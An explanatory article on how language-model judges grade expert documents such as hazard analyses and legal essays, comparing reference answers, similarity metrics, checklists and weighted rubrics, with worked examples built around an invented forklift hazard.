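# Language-model judges for expert documents: how they grade and how well they agree with human experts

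## What a language-model judge is, and which documents it grades

A language-model judge is a large language model prompted or trained to score or compare pieces of writing. It reads a task, a document written in response, and a set of criteria, then returns a grade, usually with reasons. Such judges became known for grading chatbot replies. Researchers now also use them to grade expert documents, which are free-form works, such as a hazard analysis, a legal opinion or a research proposal, that normally take a specialist to write and to assess.

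Language-model judges are attractive because they grade much faster than human experts. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), business specialists graded six language models' answers to 413 questions based on real executive decisions. Grading the six answers to a single question took around five hours, and the whole exercise took more than 4,000 hours. A model can do the same reading in minutes, but it is much less clear that its grades deserve the same trust.

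### What goes in and what comes out

In *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) write the arrangement as a single function. With the letters slightly changed, it is

$(Y, E, F) = J(T, C, X, R)$

The judge $J$ takes as input the type of evaluation $T$, the criteria $C$, the document $X$ and, optionally, a reference answer $R$ that experts wrote or approved. It produces a result $Y$, an explanation $E$ and feedback $F$ on how to improve the document. The result may be a number from 1 to 5, a label such as "correct", or a choice between two documents.

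The formula has no separate place for the original task, which a judge of expert work almost always needs. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, put the task first in the judge's instructions, followed by the form the judgment should take and any criteria or references. They treat the explanation as optional and extract the final judgment from the reply. Researchers later compare that judgment with the experts' own. The explanation helps a human reader, but nothing in the set-up guarantees that the reasons it gives produced the score.

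In pointwise judging, the model scores one document on a scale. In pairwise judging, it picks the better of two. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates (ten documents make 45 pairs), whereas single scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. The two formats are also not interchangeable. As Li and colleagues note, a judge may score document A at 5 and document B at 4 but not prefer A when comparing the two directly. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. The format matters for safety work because a reviewer has to accept or reject an analysis, and a pairwise judge may pick the better of two analyses when neither is acceptable.

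The other choice is whether to give the judge a reference. In reference-anchored judging, the prompt includes a reference, and the judge scores the document by how well it matches the reference in substance. In reference-free judging, the judge uses only the task and the criteria. According to Li and colleagues, reference-anchored judging is limited by the quality and variety of the references, while reference-free judging works poorly in fields where the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

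A small test by Zheng and colleagues suggests how much an anchor can help. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to judge answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. With a worked solution in the prompt, that fell to 3 of 20. GPT-4 had written those solutions itself before it saw the answers, so it could often solve the problems but was still misled by the answers it was judging. Ten questions is a tiny sample, but the result suggests that a knowledgeable model is not automatically a good grader.

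### From chat answers to expert work

The same 2023 study is the source of the often-repeated figure that judges agree with people about 80% of the time. Six models answered 80 two-part questions on writing, mathematics, general knowledge and other subjects, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%, against 33% for guessing. Agreement rose from about 70% when the two models were close in strength to nearly 100% when they were far apart.

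This was a real result about chat, but it is only weak evidence about expert documents. The voters chose the reply they preferred rather than checking a document against a professional standard. Zheng and colleagues say that their study emphasises helpfulness and largely neglects safety. The answers were also short. Chen and colleagues found that they averaged 194 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 9,250 for the research reports, surveys, reviews and other long texts in their own collection. On those longer texts, they found that judges were unstable from one kind of document to the next.

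### The safety documents

A hazard analysis is a document that records a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, define a hazard as a potential condition of the system that, under worst-case assumptions about its state or surroundings, may contribute to a loss. Hazard analysis methods give the search an order, but analysts still produce the content by brainstorming, so it depends on their experience, attention and imagination.

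Four methods come up often. In Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), analysts list how each part can fail and trace the effects. In a Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP), common in the process industries, a team works through the plant's piping diagram one section at a time. For each section, the team imagines a deviation, such as no flow or too much pressure, and records its causes, consequences and safeguards.

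System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines how a system is controlled, so it can identify possible accidents in which no part has failed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes its four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, then draw the system as a set of controllers and feedback loops. Next, they look for control actions that would be unsafe if missing, wrongly given, mistimed or of the wrong duration. Last, they work out scenarios that could lead to those unsafe actions. A system with 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios, all of which someone must review.

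ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, prescribes a form of hazard analysis called Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA). Engineers describe the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause, then rate each for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether the people involved could still avert harm). They use a lookup table to convert the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which determines how strict the later safety requirements must be. SAFARI is a benchmark of 3,000 industrial HARA cases with a judge built to grade them.

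An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its use. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is that the system is safe. Whereas a hazard analysis lists what could go wrong, a safety case has to persuade a reader that the designers have dealt with it.

None of these documents comes with an answer key. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, gives three reasons. First, the right rating depends on context, since an unexpected movement of a robot's arm may be minor in a supervised assembly cell and critical in the home of a person with dementia. Second, nobody can verify before deployment that an analysis has found every failure. Third, competent engineers disagree, and five of them would draw five different fault trees for the same system (the paper only asserts this, but it is believable). Siddique concludes that safety analysis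 cannot be benchmarked at all. That seems right, or nearly right, for a complete analysis of a new system, but too strong for a single entry about a fixed situation, because a reader can check whether the entry covers the facts that make the situation dangerous.

### An invented example: the forklift on the ramp

The following invented case loosely follows the form of a HARA entry. A forklift is carrying a load down a wet loading ramp when a fault in the drive controller makes it speed up without a command from the driver. People are working on foot at the bottom of the ramp.

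The expert's entry, which serves as the reference, reads:

> On the wet ramp, the forklift accelerates without a command. The tyres lose grip, the brakes cannot stop the truck, and it strikes a worker at the foot of the ramp. The driver and workers on foot are at risk.

A second entry is terse but complete:

> Uncommanded acceleration, wet ramp. Tyres slip, braking fails, worker at bottom hit. Driver and pedestrians at risk.

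A third is fluent, and omits the wet ramp:

> The forklift accelerates without a command from the driver. The driver cannot stop it in time, and it strikes a worker standing nearby. The driver and workers on foot in the area are at risk.

The third entry is more fluent than the second, but it is worse. A driver has a fair chance of braking in time on a dry, level floor but a much smaller chance on a wet slope. An engineer who relied on the third entry could rate the event as easier to control than it is and ask for weaker protection.

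### Why simpler scores fail

Long before language-model judges, researchers had automatic ways to compare a text with a reference. The oldest count shared words, as the metrics ROUGE and BLEU do in slightly different ways. The simplest form of ROUGE is easy to work out by hand. The terse forklift entry has 17 words, of which 9 also occur in the expert's 39. The fluent entry has 37 words, of which 26 match. The usual summary is the F1 score, which balances the share of the candidate's words that match against the share of the reference's words that it covers. Here it is twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the two texts:

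- terse entry: 2 × 9 / (17 + 39) = 0.32
- fluent entry: 2 × 26 / (37 + 39) = 0.68

The defective entry scores more than twice as high as the complete one, and six of its 26 matches are the word "the". Different invented wording would give different numbers, but the mechanism is general. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reject surface matching for hazard texts for the same reason: several differently worded entries can all be valid.

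The problem also occurs with real expert documents. On 32 EuroExec questions with expert-written answers, the specialists' average marks for the six models ranged from 3.10 to 4.15 out of 5, while the ROUGE scores ranged only from 0.36 to 0.43. The model the specialists rated best tied on ROUGE with the one they rated third. Across individual answers, the correlation with the experts' marks was 0.37 for ROUGE and 0.27 for BLEU, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This shows some agreement, but Arnal and colleagues found that it did not extend to the ranking of the models.

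Embedding scores are meant to compare the meaning of texts rather than their exact wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, arranged so that texts with related meanings get similar numbers. BERTScore, the best-known metric of this type, computes an embedding for every token in context, matches each token to its closest counterpart in the other text, and averages the similarities. This method handles paraphrase better than word matching does, but it handles poorly the small changes that reverse or inflate a meaning, which is a problem for safety documents because they contain many critical details.

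Numbers are one such detail. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used BERTScore to compare three sentences about revenue growth. It rated the sentences with "4%" and "40%" as more alike (0.976) than those with "3.56%" and "4%" (0.964). The tokenizer had split 3.56 into pieces, while 4 and 40 share a digit. When the researchers varied a number at random within one sentence, BERTScore ranked the nearest variant above the farthest 92% of the time. But in the hardest test, which compared pairs of sentences from different contexts, it did no better than chance, and neither did a version with extra training on financial text.

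Similarity scores can also miss negation. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about grant funding had a similarity of 0.98 with its negation, but only 0.96 with a version that added a harmless "very well".

*What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a paper on decoding language from brain recordings, reports that fixed outputs, which ignored the brain signal, could still earn comparatively high embedding scores. According to the paper, this happens because such scores can reward fluent, generic text and penalise omission, the fault in the forklift entry, too lightly.

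Researchers can tell a judge what to look for, which they cannot do with metrics such as BERTScore. In *Pass or Fail?*, Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026) tested both BERTScore and a judge on open questions from Greek school and university entrance exams. They gave the judge a role, such as that of a strict national examiner, and detailed marking rules for each subject. They concluded that traditional word-based metrics are inadequate for evaluating complex reasoning. However, the judge occasionally gave wrong answers a quarter of the marks for effort.

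The clearest warning in safety engineering against grading documents by their similarity to an expert's comes from a HAZOP study. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (*Safety Science*, 2026), Lee, Park and colleagues gave four models the same piping and instrumentation diagram and the same prompt, then compared the resulting worksheets, dozens of pages long, with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86% F1 for similarity to the expert worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were semantically valid. This is probably because worksheets for the same plant share equipment names, deviations and stock phrases whether or not the reasoning connecting them is sound. Newer models than those tested, which included GPT-4o, may well write more valid scenarios, but the similarity score would still be an unreliable measure of validity.

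A judge can have these problems too, even though it can read. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), a study of how models damage documents they edit, found that a ROUGE variant penalized harmless rewording too heavily, while embedding scores and language-model judges both overrated documents with consequential errors. A judge could overrate the fluent forklift entry in the same way. If the prompt contains neither the scenario nor the expert's entry, the judge has no evidence that there was a ramp.

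## Reference answers and how a judge compares a document with them

An expert's reference can supply missing facts, such as the wet ramp. It also sets the standard for the grade, so a gap or mistake in the reference can cause a grading error. How often that happens depends on who wrote the reference and how the judge compares the two texts.

### Who writes the reference

Expert references are slow to produce. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,050 tasks from nine fields, including law, medicine, chemistry and cybersecurity, each with a reference written by a person. A proficient lawyer takes over ten hours to summarise a complex case, because it can involve hundreds of court filings. Experts also took more than ten hours to work out what such a summary has to cover.

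That cost leads some researchers to let models help write the references. *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models plan and revise long texts, started with professional essays, reports, contracts and fiction, and derived an instruction that each text could have answered. Three models then wrote their own versions. When a model's version beat the human text in a blind comparison, which happened 10.5% of the time, it became the reference. This is reasonable for general writing, where a careful reader can see which of two texts is better. It is riskier for a hazard analysis, because the version that reads better may be the one that leaves out a hazard. A model-written reference may also miss the same things as the models being tested.

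Asking people to approve a model's draft is only a partial remedy, since they may approve it without checking it carefully. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* suggests a process where people take the first step and AI then extends their work.

Benchmark builders settle disagreements between contributors in different ways. For *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), a study of hazard warnings for household robots, five authors wrote test cases separately and then checked one another's labels. Chen and colleagues had two annotators grade each research report and brought in a third when their scores were far apart. For clinical reviews, they averaged eight annotators' preferences.

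An editor can't average two experts' lists of hazards, but can merge them or keep only the entries they share. Merging makes every candidate document look less complete, while keeping only the shared entries makes more of a candidate's entries look wrong. Merging seems better for safety work, since a hazard that only one expert noticed can still be real.

### Comparing whole texts

The simplest method is to put the entire reference in the prompt and ask for one score. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, the judge receives the case, the reference solution and a model's essay. It is instructed to align the essay with the reference section by section and assess correctness, completeness, legal reasoning, structure and citations. It then gives a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

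The judge may credit a departure from the reference solution only if the departure is legally sound. Some rule of this kind is necessary because lawyers can reach a defensible result in more than one way. But the reference can't show whether a departure is sound, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge of the law.

*GPBam* includes a simple check on the judge. For each case, the researchers also submit the reference solution itself, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A working judge should give the reference solution close to full marks and the other two very low marks. The solution to a different case is the most revealing control because it is expert legal prose about the wrong problem, so a good mark for it would show that the judge is rewarding style. The same check would suit a judge of hazard analyses, with a worksheet from another plant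 as the mismatched answer.

A single overall score can hide a large error. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the question was how to simulate an external electric field in a chemical system when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, mostly on software syntax and general background, with only a few sentences on orientation. Alibaba's model Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The omission would have been much harder to miss if the judge had been required to check "how to handle uncertain orientation" as a separate item.

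### Matching item by item

Ruan and colleagues built their method, CLEAR, around separate items of this kind. Experts first write or approve a checklist for the type of document. For a legal case summary, the checklist has 26 items on average, such as the cause of action and the remedy sought. GPT-4o then extracts what the reference contains on each item, or enters "N/A" if there is nothing. Qwen2.5-72B, a cheaper model, does the same for the candidate document.

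Finally, GPT-4o checks whether the reference's entry for each item contains everything in the candidate's entry, and whether the candidate's entry contains everything in the reference's. For example, the reference might list an injunction and damages as the remedy sought, while the candidate lists only the injunction. The candidate's entry passes the first check because the reference also lists the injunction, but it fails the second because it omits damages.

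Precision is the share of items that pass the first check, and recall is the share that pass the second. As with word overlap, the F1 score balances the two by taking their harmonic mean.

The best of 11 models had an average F1 of only 26.8%, even though models produced content for more than 67% of the required items. The models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would presumably do better. Still, the gap shows that checking whether a document has something under every heading can be misleading.

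The evidence that CLEAR grades well is incomplete. On four tasks, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash compared the same checklists and agreed with kappas of 0.81 to 0.89 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). People and models also checked the extraction step on two tasks and found it more than 90% faithful and complete. But the two models could be making the same mistake, so their agreement does not show that either agrees with an expert. And if the extractor overlooks a point, the candidate appears to have omitted it.

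CLEAR also depends on knowing in advance what the document should cover. That works for a case summary, which always needs to state a remedy, but less well for a hazard analysis, because nobody can write a checklist item for every hazard without first doing the analysis. To grade a hazard analysis, the judge instead has to pair up entries from two open-ended lists.

### A worked example

Suppose that an expert reference lists 8 hazards and a candidate analysis lists 10. The judge finds that 6 of them match.

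- Precision is 6/10 = 0.60, the share of the candidate's hazards that are in the reference.
- Recall is 6/8 = 0.75, the share of the reference's hazards that the candidate found.
- F1 is 2 × 6 / (10 + 8) = 0.67.

On these figures, four of the candidate's ten hazards look like errors. Experts then review those four and decide that three are valid hazards missing from the reference. The candidate's true precision is therefore 9/10 = 0.90.

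The other figures change as well. There are now at least 11 valid hazards, the 8 in the reference and the 3 new ones. The candidate found 9 of them, so its recall is 0.82 and its F1 is 0.86. The reference found 8, so its own recall is 0.73. In other words, the candidate that scored 0.67 against the expert's list was more complete than the expert's list. (Both lists may have missed further hazards, which none of these figures can reveal.)

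This error gets worse as candidates improve, because a stronger analysis lists more valid hazards that the expert overlooked and loses marks for each one. Recall against the reference is more dependable, since the two expert hazards that the candidate missed are real omissions whatever else it found. Low precision is better treated as a reason for an expert to review the unmatched entries, of which there are only four in this example.

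### Deciding what counts as a match

The calculation assumes that the judge got the six matches right. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, show how much can depend on the matching method. Their tool, Constitutional Meta-STPA, can run STPA on the same system with several models and compare the results. An early version compared the identifiers that models gave to each entry, so it reported total disagreement even where two models had named the same controller in different words.

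Its replacement uses word overlap. The tool removes filler words, then divides the number of words that two entries share by the number of distinct words in both. It accepts the best pairs that score above 0.4. As a cross-check, the researchers matched the same lists with embeddings, which found far more pairs:

| Type of entry | Matched by word overlap | Matched by embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 25.7% | 86.8% |
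| Hazards | 19.6% | 70.7% |
| Controllers | 75.3% | 78.7% |
| Unsafe control actions | 22.2% | 75.2% |
| Safety constraints | 15.7% | 58.4% |

Word overlap gave match rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower for every type except controllers, which usually have short, similar names. In the worked example, a gap that large could make a good analysis look very poor.

The embedding figures could still be wrong. The invented entries "The pump delivers the drug during an alarm" and "The pump withholds the drug during an alarm" share three of their five distinct content words, a score of 0.6, so word overlap would match them even though they describe opposite failures. Embeddings are prone to the same mistake, as the earlier examples of negation showed. Tetteh and colleagues treat the embedding rate as an upper bound, which seems right. They also compared models' analyses with each other, not with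 an expert reference, and no safety engineers checked the pairs.

The lists may also differ in how finely they divide the problem. Given the same instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 produced an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system and GPT-4o produced 45. The tool divides the number of matches by the length of the longer list, so the match rate for lists of these lengths would be only 25% even if every one of GPT-4o's entries had a match.

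An expert might list eight broad hazards where a model lists forty narrow ones. If several narrow entries can match one broad hazard, restating the same hazard can raise a candidate's precision. If only one entry can match, a candidate loses marks for being more detailed. The judge's designer has to choose between these rules and should report which one they used.

A language-model judge should handle paraphrase better than either automatic method. Choi and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide whether a model had identified the same household hazard as a human-written reference. They compared GPT-4o's decisions on 100 cases with the majority vote of three computer science undergraduates, and the kappa was 0.90. Agreement was high, but the students were not safety experts and the hazards were everyday ones.

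The judge was sometimes too literal. One reference described a paper wrapper caught between the plates of a hair straightener, while the model described a straightener placed on a paper document. People saw the same fire risk in both, but the judge rejected the match because the objects were in different positions. It also rejected a sponge inside a microwave door as a match for a tea towel across the door, although people regarded both as foreign objects obstructing the door. In another case it was more lenient, and accepted "some liquid spilled on the floor" as a match for water pooled in front of a dishwasher.

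The majority vote agreed with GPT-4o in 95% of cases, so these patterns rest on about five disagreements. It is also unclear whether the judge was wrong in all of them. Moving the paper away from the straightener deals with both descriptions, but someone warned about a sponge could remove it and leave the towel in place.

A sensible rule would be to count two hazards as equivalent if the same safeguard would address both. A separate experiment by Choi and colleagues suggests that misidentifying the hazard can change which safeguard is chosen. Models planning a robot's actions chose the same remedy as people 90.4% of the time when they received the correct hazard and risk type, but 58.6% of the time when they received the correct risk type and the wrong hazard. Despite the high kappa, Choi and colleagues conclude that a language-model judge is not an optimal method for safety-critical settings.

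Judges can also be inconsistent about whether a document contains an item at all. Tetteh and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether hazard analyses reflected each of 29 principles, such as the rule that every safety constraint must be measurable. They compared its answers with those of a text scanner that searches for set patterns of words. Across 270 judgments, the kappa was 0.39. The researchers varied the tool's instructions five times. The scanner found 12 or 13 of the 21 main principles each time, while the judge's count ranged from 5 to 21. This suggests that the judge was less stable, but the scanner also misses paraphrases. Without expert labels, the kappa shows only how well two imperfect methods agreed, not how often the judge was wrong.

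### What a reference adds

References help most clearly when the judge cannot answer the question on its own. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 model responses with human labels for correctness, including answers to a new set of finance questions. Judges graded poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. Giving them good human-written references greatly improved their agreement with the human graders.

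*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports a similar effect. Models that had answered a question wrongly could still grade other answers to it accurately once they had the reference. They could also be stricter than human graders, who accepted a version of Neil Armstrong's first words on the moon that left out one "a", while the models marked it wrong. Such strictness is reasonable for an exact quotation but unhelpful when two engineers describe the same hazard differently.

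The benefit is less consistent for long documents. Chen and colleagues tested eight judge set-ups, using seven models, with no aid, a rubric, a reference, or both. The table shows how often the judges' judgments matched the human ones, averaged over the eight set-ups. It leaves out creative writing, which had no suitable references.

| What the judge received | All tasks | Checking a final answer | Other tasks |
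|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 52.6% | 54.9% | 52.2% |
| Rubric only | 55.4% | 54.7% | 55.5% |
| Reference only | 58.7% | 81.7% | 54.1% |
| Reference and rubric | 57.9% | 78.4% | 53.7% |

References appear to be the best aid overall, but most of their advantage comes from one task, in which the judge reads a long chain of reasoning and decides whether the final answer agrees with a known one. On the other tasks, rubrics helped slightly more.

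Reference answers improve agreement on some tasks but not others. On one set of research reports, references raised agreement from 54.8% to 62.7%, and rubrics raised it to 70.8%. On clinical reviews, where annotators compared depth of insight, references did not help: agreement was 51.6% without them and 50.3% with them. An expert's review shows one way to be insightful, and a judge cannot easily tell from it whether a different review is equally good.

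Surprisingly, a reference and a rubric together did no better than a reference alone. This may be partly because long documents, references and rubrics sometimes exceeded the amount of text that a model could accept, and Chen and colleagues counted those failures as wrong judgments. For hazard analysis, the results support giving the judge a reference for one entry at a time, because that is closer to checking a known answer than to grading a whole report.

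### When the reference is wrong

A judge can also fail to follow the reference it is given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones for short factual questions from four datasets. For example, the reference for a question about the best goalkeeper might change from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who was not a footballer. The judge then graded two answers, one naming each person. Since its task was to grade by the reference, it should have accepted Joyce John II and rejected Buffon.

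On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with randomly chosen replacements. The lower score is not quite the same as guessing, because a judge that always rejected both answers would also score 50%, and judges often rejected an answer that matched the reference they were given. Accuracy was 77.1% with wrong but plausible replacements, which are more like the mistakes an expert would make.

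Judges seem to make these errors because they rely more on their own knowledge than on the reference. When the replacement was the answer the judge would have given, it lost almost no accuracy. Replacing a name with a famous person's reduced accuracy more than replacing it with an obscure person's, probably because more of the judge's knowledge conflicted with the famous name. Asking the judge to reason step by step, showing it examples and giving it more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

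This and *No Free Labels* suggest that a reference helps most when the judge has little knowledge of the question, and least when it has high confidence in a different answer.

Lee and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that the problem is a fundamental limitation that persists in more capable models. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones, but models that reason before answering did much better. On the science questions with random replacements, Qwen-3-30B lost 49 percentage points without extended reasoning and 14 with it. GPT-5 lost 2.3 points on those questions and no more than 2.8 on any of the four datasets.

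Even so, the remaining risk matters for safety documents, because an expert reference is often most valuable where a system is unusual. Suppose opening a vent is normally the right response to high pressure in a tank, but this particular tank vents into an occupied room, so the expert lists opening the vent as a hazard. A judge that relied on general knowledge could mark down a candidate document for agreeing with the expert.

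Tests with short factual questions cannot show how often a judge would override the reference when grading a long analysis. A developer could find out by changing a site-specific fact in both the reference and a matching candidate, then checking whether the grade stays the same. However, a judge that always follows the reference will repeat the expert's mistakes. The judge should probably grade by the reference and report any conflict separately, so that an expert can decide which is right.

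## Rubrics, rating scales and the calculation of a score

After a judge finds the differences between a document and an expert's reference, it must decide how much each one matters. Omitting the wet ramp is worse than writing in fragments, but the judge can't learn that from the reference alone. The rubric is meant to provide this guidance by listing the criteria and describing what earns each score. Its designer decides how finely to divide the criteria, what scale to use and how to combine the results. Any of these choices can change which document scores highest.

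### One score, several scales or a checklist

With the simplest rubric, the judge gives one overall score. A rubric for a hazard entry might define a 5 as "complete and specific enough to rate the risk" and a 1 as "describes the wrong event". Nobody has to decide in advance how much each fault matters, because the judge weighs everything at once. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, identifies a drawback: a single score cannot show why the judge gave it or help anyone diagnose what went wrong.

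An analytic rubric divides quality into dimensions, such as completeness, accuracy and clarity, and gives each its own scale. A checklist divides quality further, into yes/no questions such as whether the entry states that the ramp is wet. Two engineers could easily disagree about whether an entry deserves a 3 or a 4 for completeness, but they should agree on whether it states that the ramp is wet.

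Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, present open-source software that can combine all these types of criteria in one rubric. They tested it on 100 invented chatbot conversations, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes/no question about factual accuracy, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four criteria with ordered scales. On those scales, it was within one step of the label 85% to 93% of the time. Part of the gap in exact matches arises because a judge is more likely to pick the right answer when there are only two options.

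Yes/no questions can also be hard. "Does the entry mention the wet ramp?" is easy to answer, but "Does the entry explain the accident adequately?" is still a matter of opinion. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models apply 931 yes/no criteria to reports on AI research. The models disagreed on 14% to 15% of the criteria about listing things or going into depth, and on 27.9% of those about critical analysis. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, two experts applied yes/no criteria to the same answers and reached a kappa of only 0.589. The best judges agreed with the experts about as well, at 0.60.

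### Points earned over points available

The usual way to score a checklist is to divide the points a document earns by the points available:

$\text{score} = \dfrac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the document meets it and 0 if it does not. If a criterion has its own scale, $v_i$ can be a fraction, such as 0.5 for a middle rating. Criteria that describe errors have negative weights, so they reduce the points earned without changing the points available. Rao and Callison-Burch use this formula and set any negative result to 0.

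The terse and fluent forklift entries show how much depends on the weights. The table scores both on seven invented criteria.

| Criterion | Terse entry | Fluent entry | Equal weights | Safety weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the fault | Yes | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| States that the ramp is wet | Yes | No | 1 | 5 |
| Explains why the truck cannot stop | Yes | No | 1 | 4 |
| Says who is at risk | Yes | Yes | 1 | 3 |
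| Names the vehicle | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Uses full sentences | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids shorthand | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Points available | | | 7 | 18 |

- With equal weights, the terse entry scores 4/7 = 0.57 and the fluent entry 5/7 = 0.71.
- With safety weights, the terse entry scores 15/18 = 0.83 and the fluent entry 9/18 = 0.50.

Both entries name the fault and the people at risk, so those criteria cannot affect the order. The terse entry wins only if the criteria for the ramp and the failed braking carry more weight than the three on presentation. With equal weights, it loses 3 to 2, and a rubric's author can decide the result by listing more style criteria. Criteria can also overlap. The terse entry loses one point for its fragments and another for its shorthand, which are nearly the same problem.

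Suppose the fluent entry had also placed the accident on a dry, level floor, and the rubric deducted points for a false statement about the scene. With the safety weights and a deduction of 5, its score would fall to (9 − 5)/18 = 0.22. With equal weights and a deduction of 1, it would fall to 4/7 = 0.57, which would still equal the complete entry's score.

Even with the safety weights, an entry that could mislead an engineer gets half marks. Any weighted sum has this problem, because enough small merits can make up for a serious omission. For a fact as important as the wet ramp, it seems safer to make the criterion a condition of passing, whatever the total score.

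The designer also needs a rule for criteria that the judge cannot assess. The software by Rao and Callison-Burch lets a judge answer "cannot assess", and users choose whether to skip that criterion or count it as zero, partly met or failed. If the judge could not tell whether the ramp was wet and the software skipped the criterion, the fluent entry's score under the safety weights would rise from 0.50 to 9/13 = 0.69. Skipping is reasonable when a criterion does not apply, but here it would raise the entry's score only because the judge lacked information.

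It also matters whether the judge or separate software calculates the score. In *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues studied judges that compare generated sentences for oil-drilling reports with reference sentences. Their rubric had eight criteria. Matching the main drilling operation carried half the weight, and matching minor details such as fluid losses carried 6.25%. They tried asking the judge for a simple score, asking it to apply the weights, and using separate software to combine the results.

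One reason to calculate the score with separate software is that small models misapplied the weights, so a detailed rubric made their grading noisier. Models with at least 70 billion parameters could follow the rubric. Software also lets an engineer change the weights and recalculate every score without running the judge again, to see whether a ranking depends on one debatable weight.

### The dispute over splitting a rubric

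Splitting a rubric into parts sounds like an obvious improvement, but the largest direct comparison among these studies found that it made grading worse. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five methods:

- a single rubric, which the judge applies in one go
- metaprompting, in which a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail
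- a list of items, in which the judge answers a separate yes/no question about each item
- criteria decomposition, in which a model breaks the rubric into weighted criteria and sub-criteria
- automatic prompt optimisation, in which software searches for instructions that reduce the error

The researchers tested the methods with five models on school essays, biology answers, records of AI agents ordering DNA, and chatbot replies to harmful requests. Experts or other human graders had already scored all of these. The researchers measured error as the average gap between the judge's score and the human score, as a percentage of the scale's range, so a one-point gap on a scale from 0 to 6 is an error of about 17%.

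The single rubric did best overall. The report credits it with cutting the error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but that figure compares the single rubric on the five main models with the same method on weaker judges. The weaker judges were GPT-4.1 nano for the DNA tasks and Prometheus, an older open model trained for grading, for the harmful requests. The difference is therefore mostly evidence that better models grade more accurately, and it doesn't measure the effect of splitting a rubric.

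The next table gives the average error for the two benchmarks on which Dev and colleagues tested decomposition.

| Judge | Essays, single rubric | Essays, decomposed | Harmful requests, single rubric | Harmful requests, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6% | 18.0% | 13.3% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4% | 13.6% | 9.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8% | 14.2% | 11.4% | 21.8% |
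| GPT-4o | 11.9% | 15.5% | 10.5% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 25.1% |

Decomposition did worse in all ten comparisons, although the difference was negligible with GPT-4.1 on essays. The comparisons tested one kind of decomposition, in which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the criteria and an algorithm then tuned their weights on 85 model-written answers. Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights fitted those artificial answers too closely.

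The tasks also favoured a single score. The experts had graded the essays with one overall rubric, so the single-rubric judge used the same rubric as the people it had to match. For the harmful requests, each human grader had decided only whether the chatbot complied, so a judge probably gains little by splitting that decision into nine.

The biology answers are a fairer test, because biologists had written a separate list of points for each question. Checking the points one at a time reduced the error of the three smaller models (from 26.3% to 15.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku) but slightly increased the error of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. There were only 48 answers, so many of these differences could be due to chance. On the DNA tasks, the list did worse than the single rubric with every model. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default, but suggest trying a list with small models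 or long sets of criteria.

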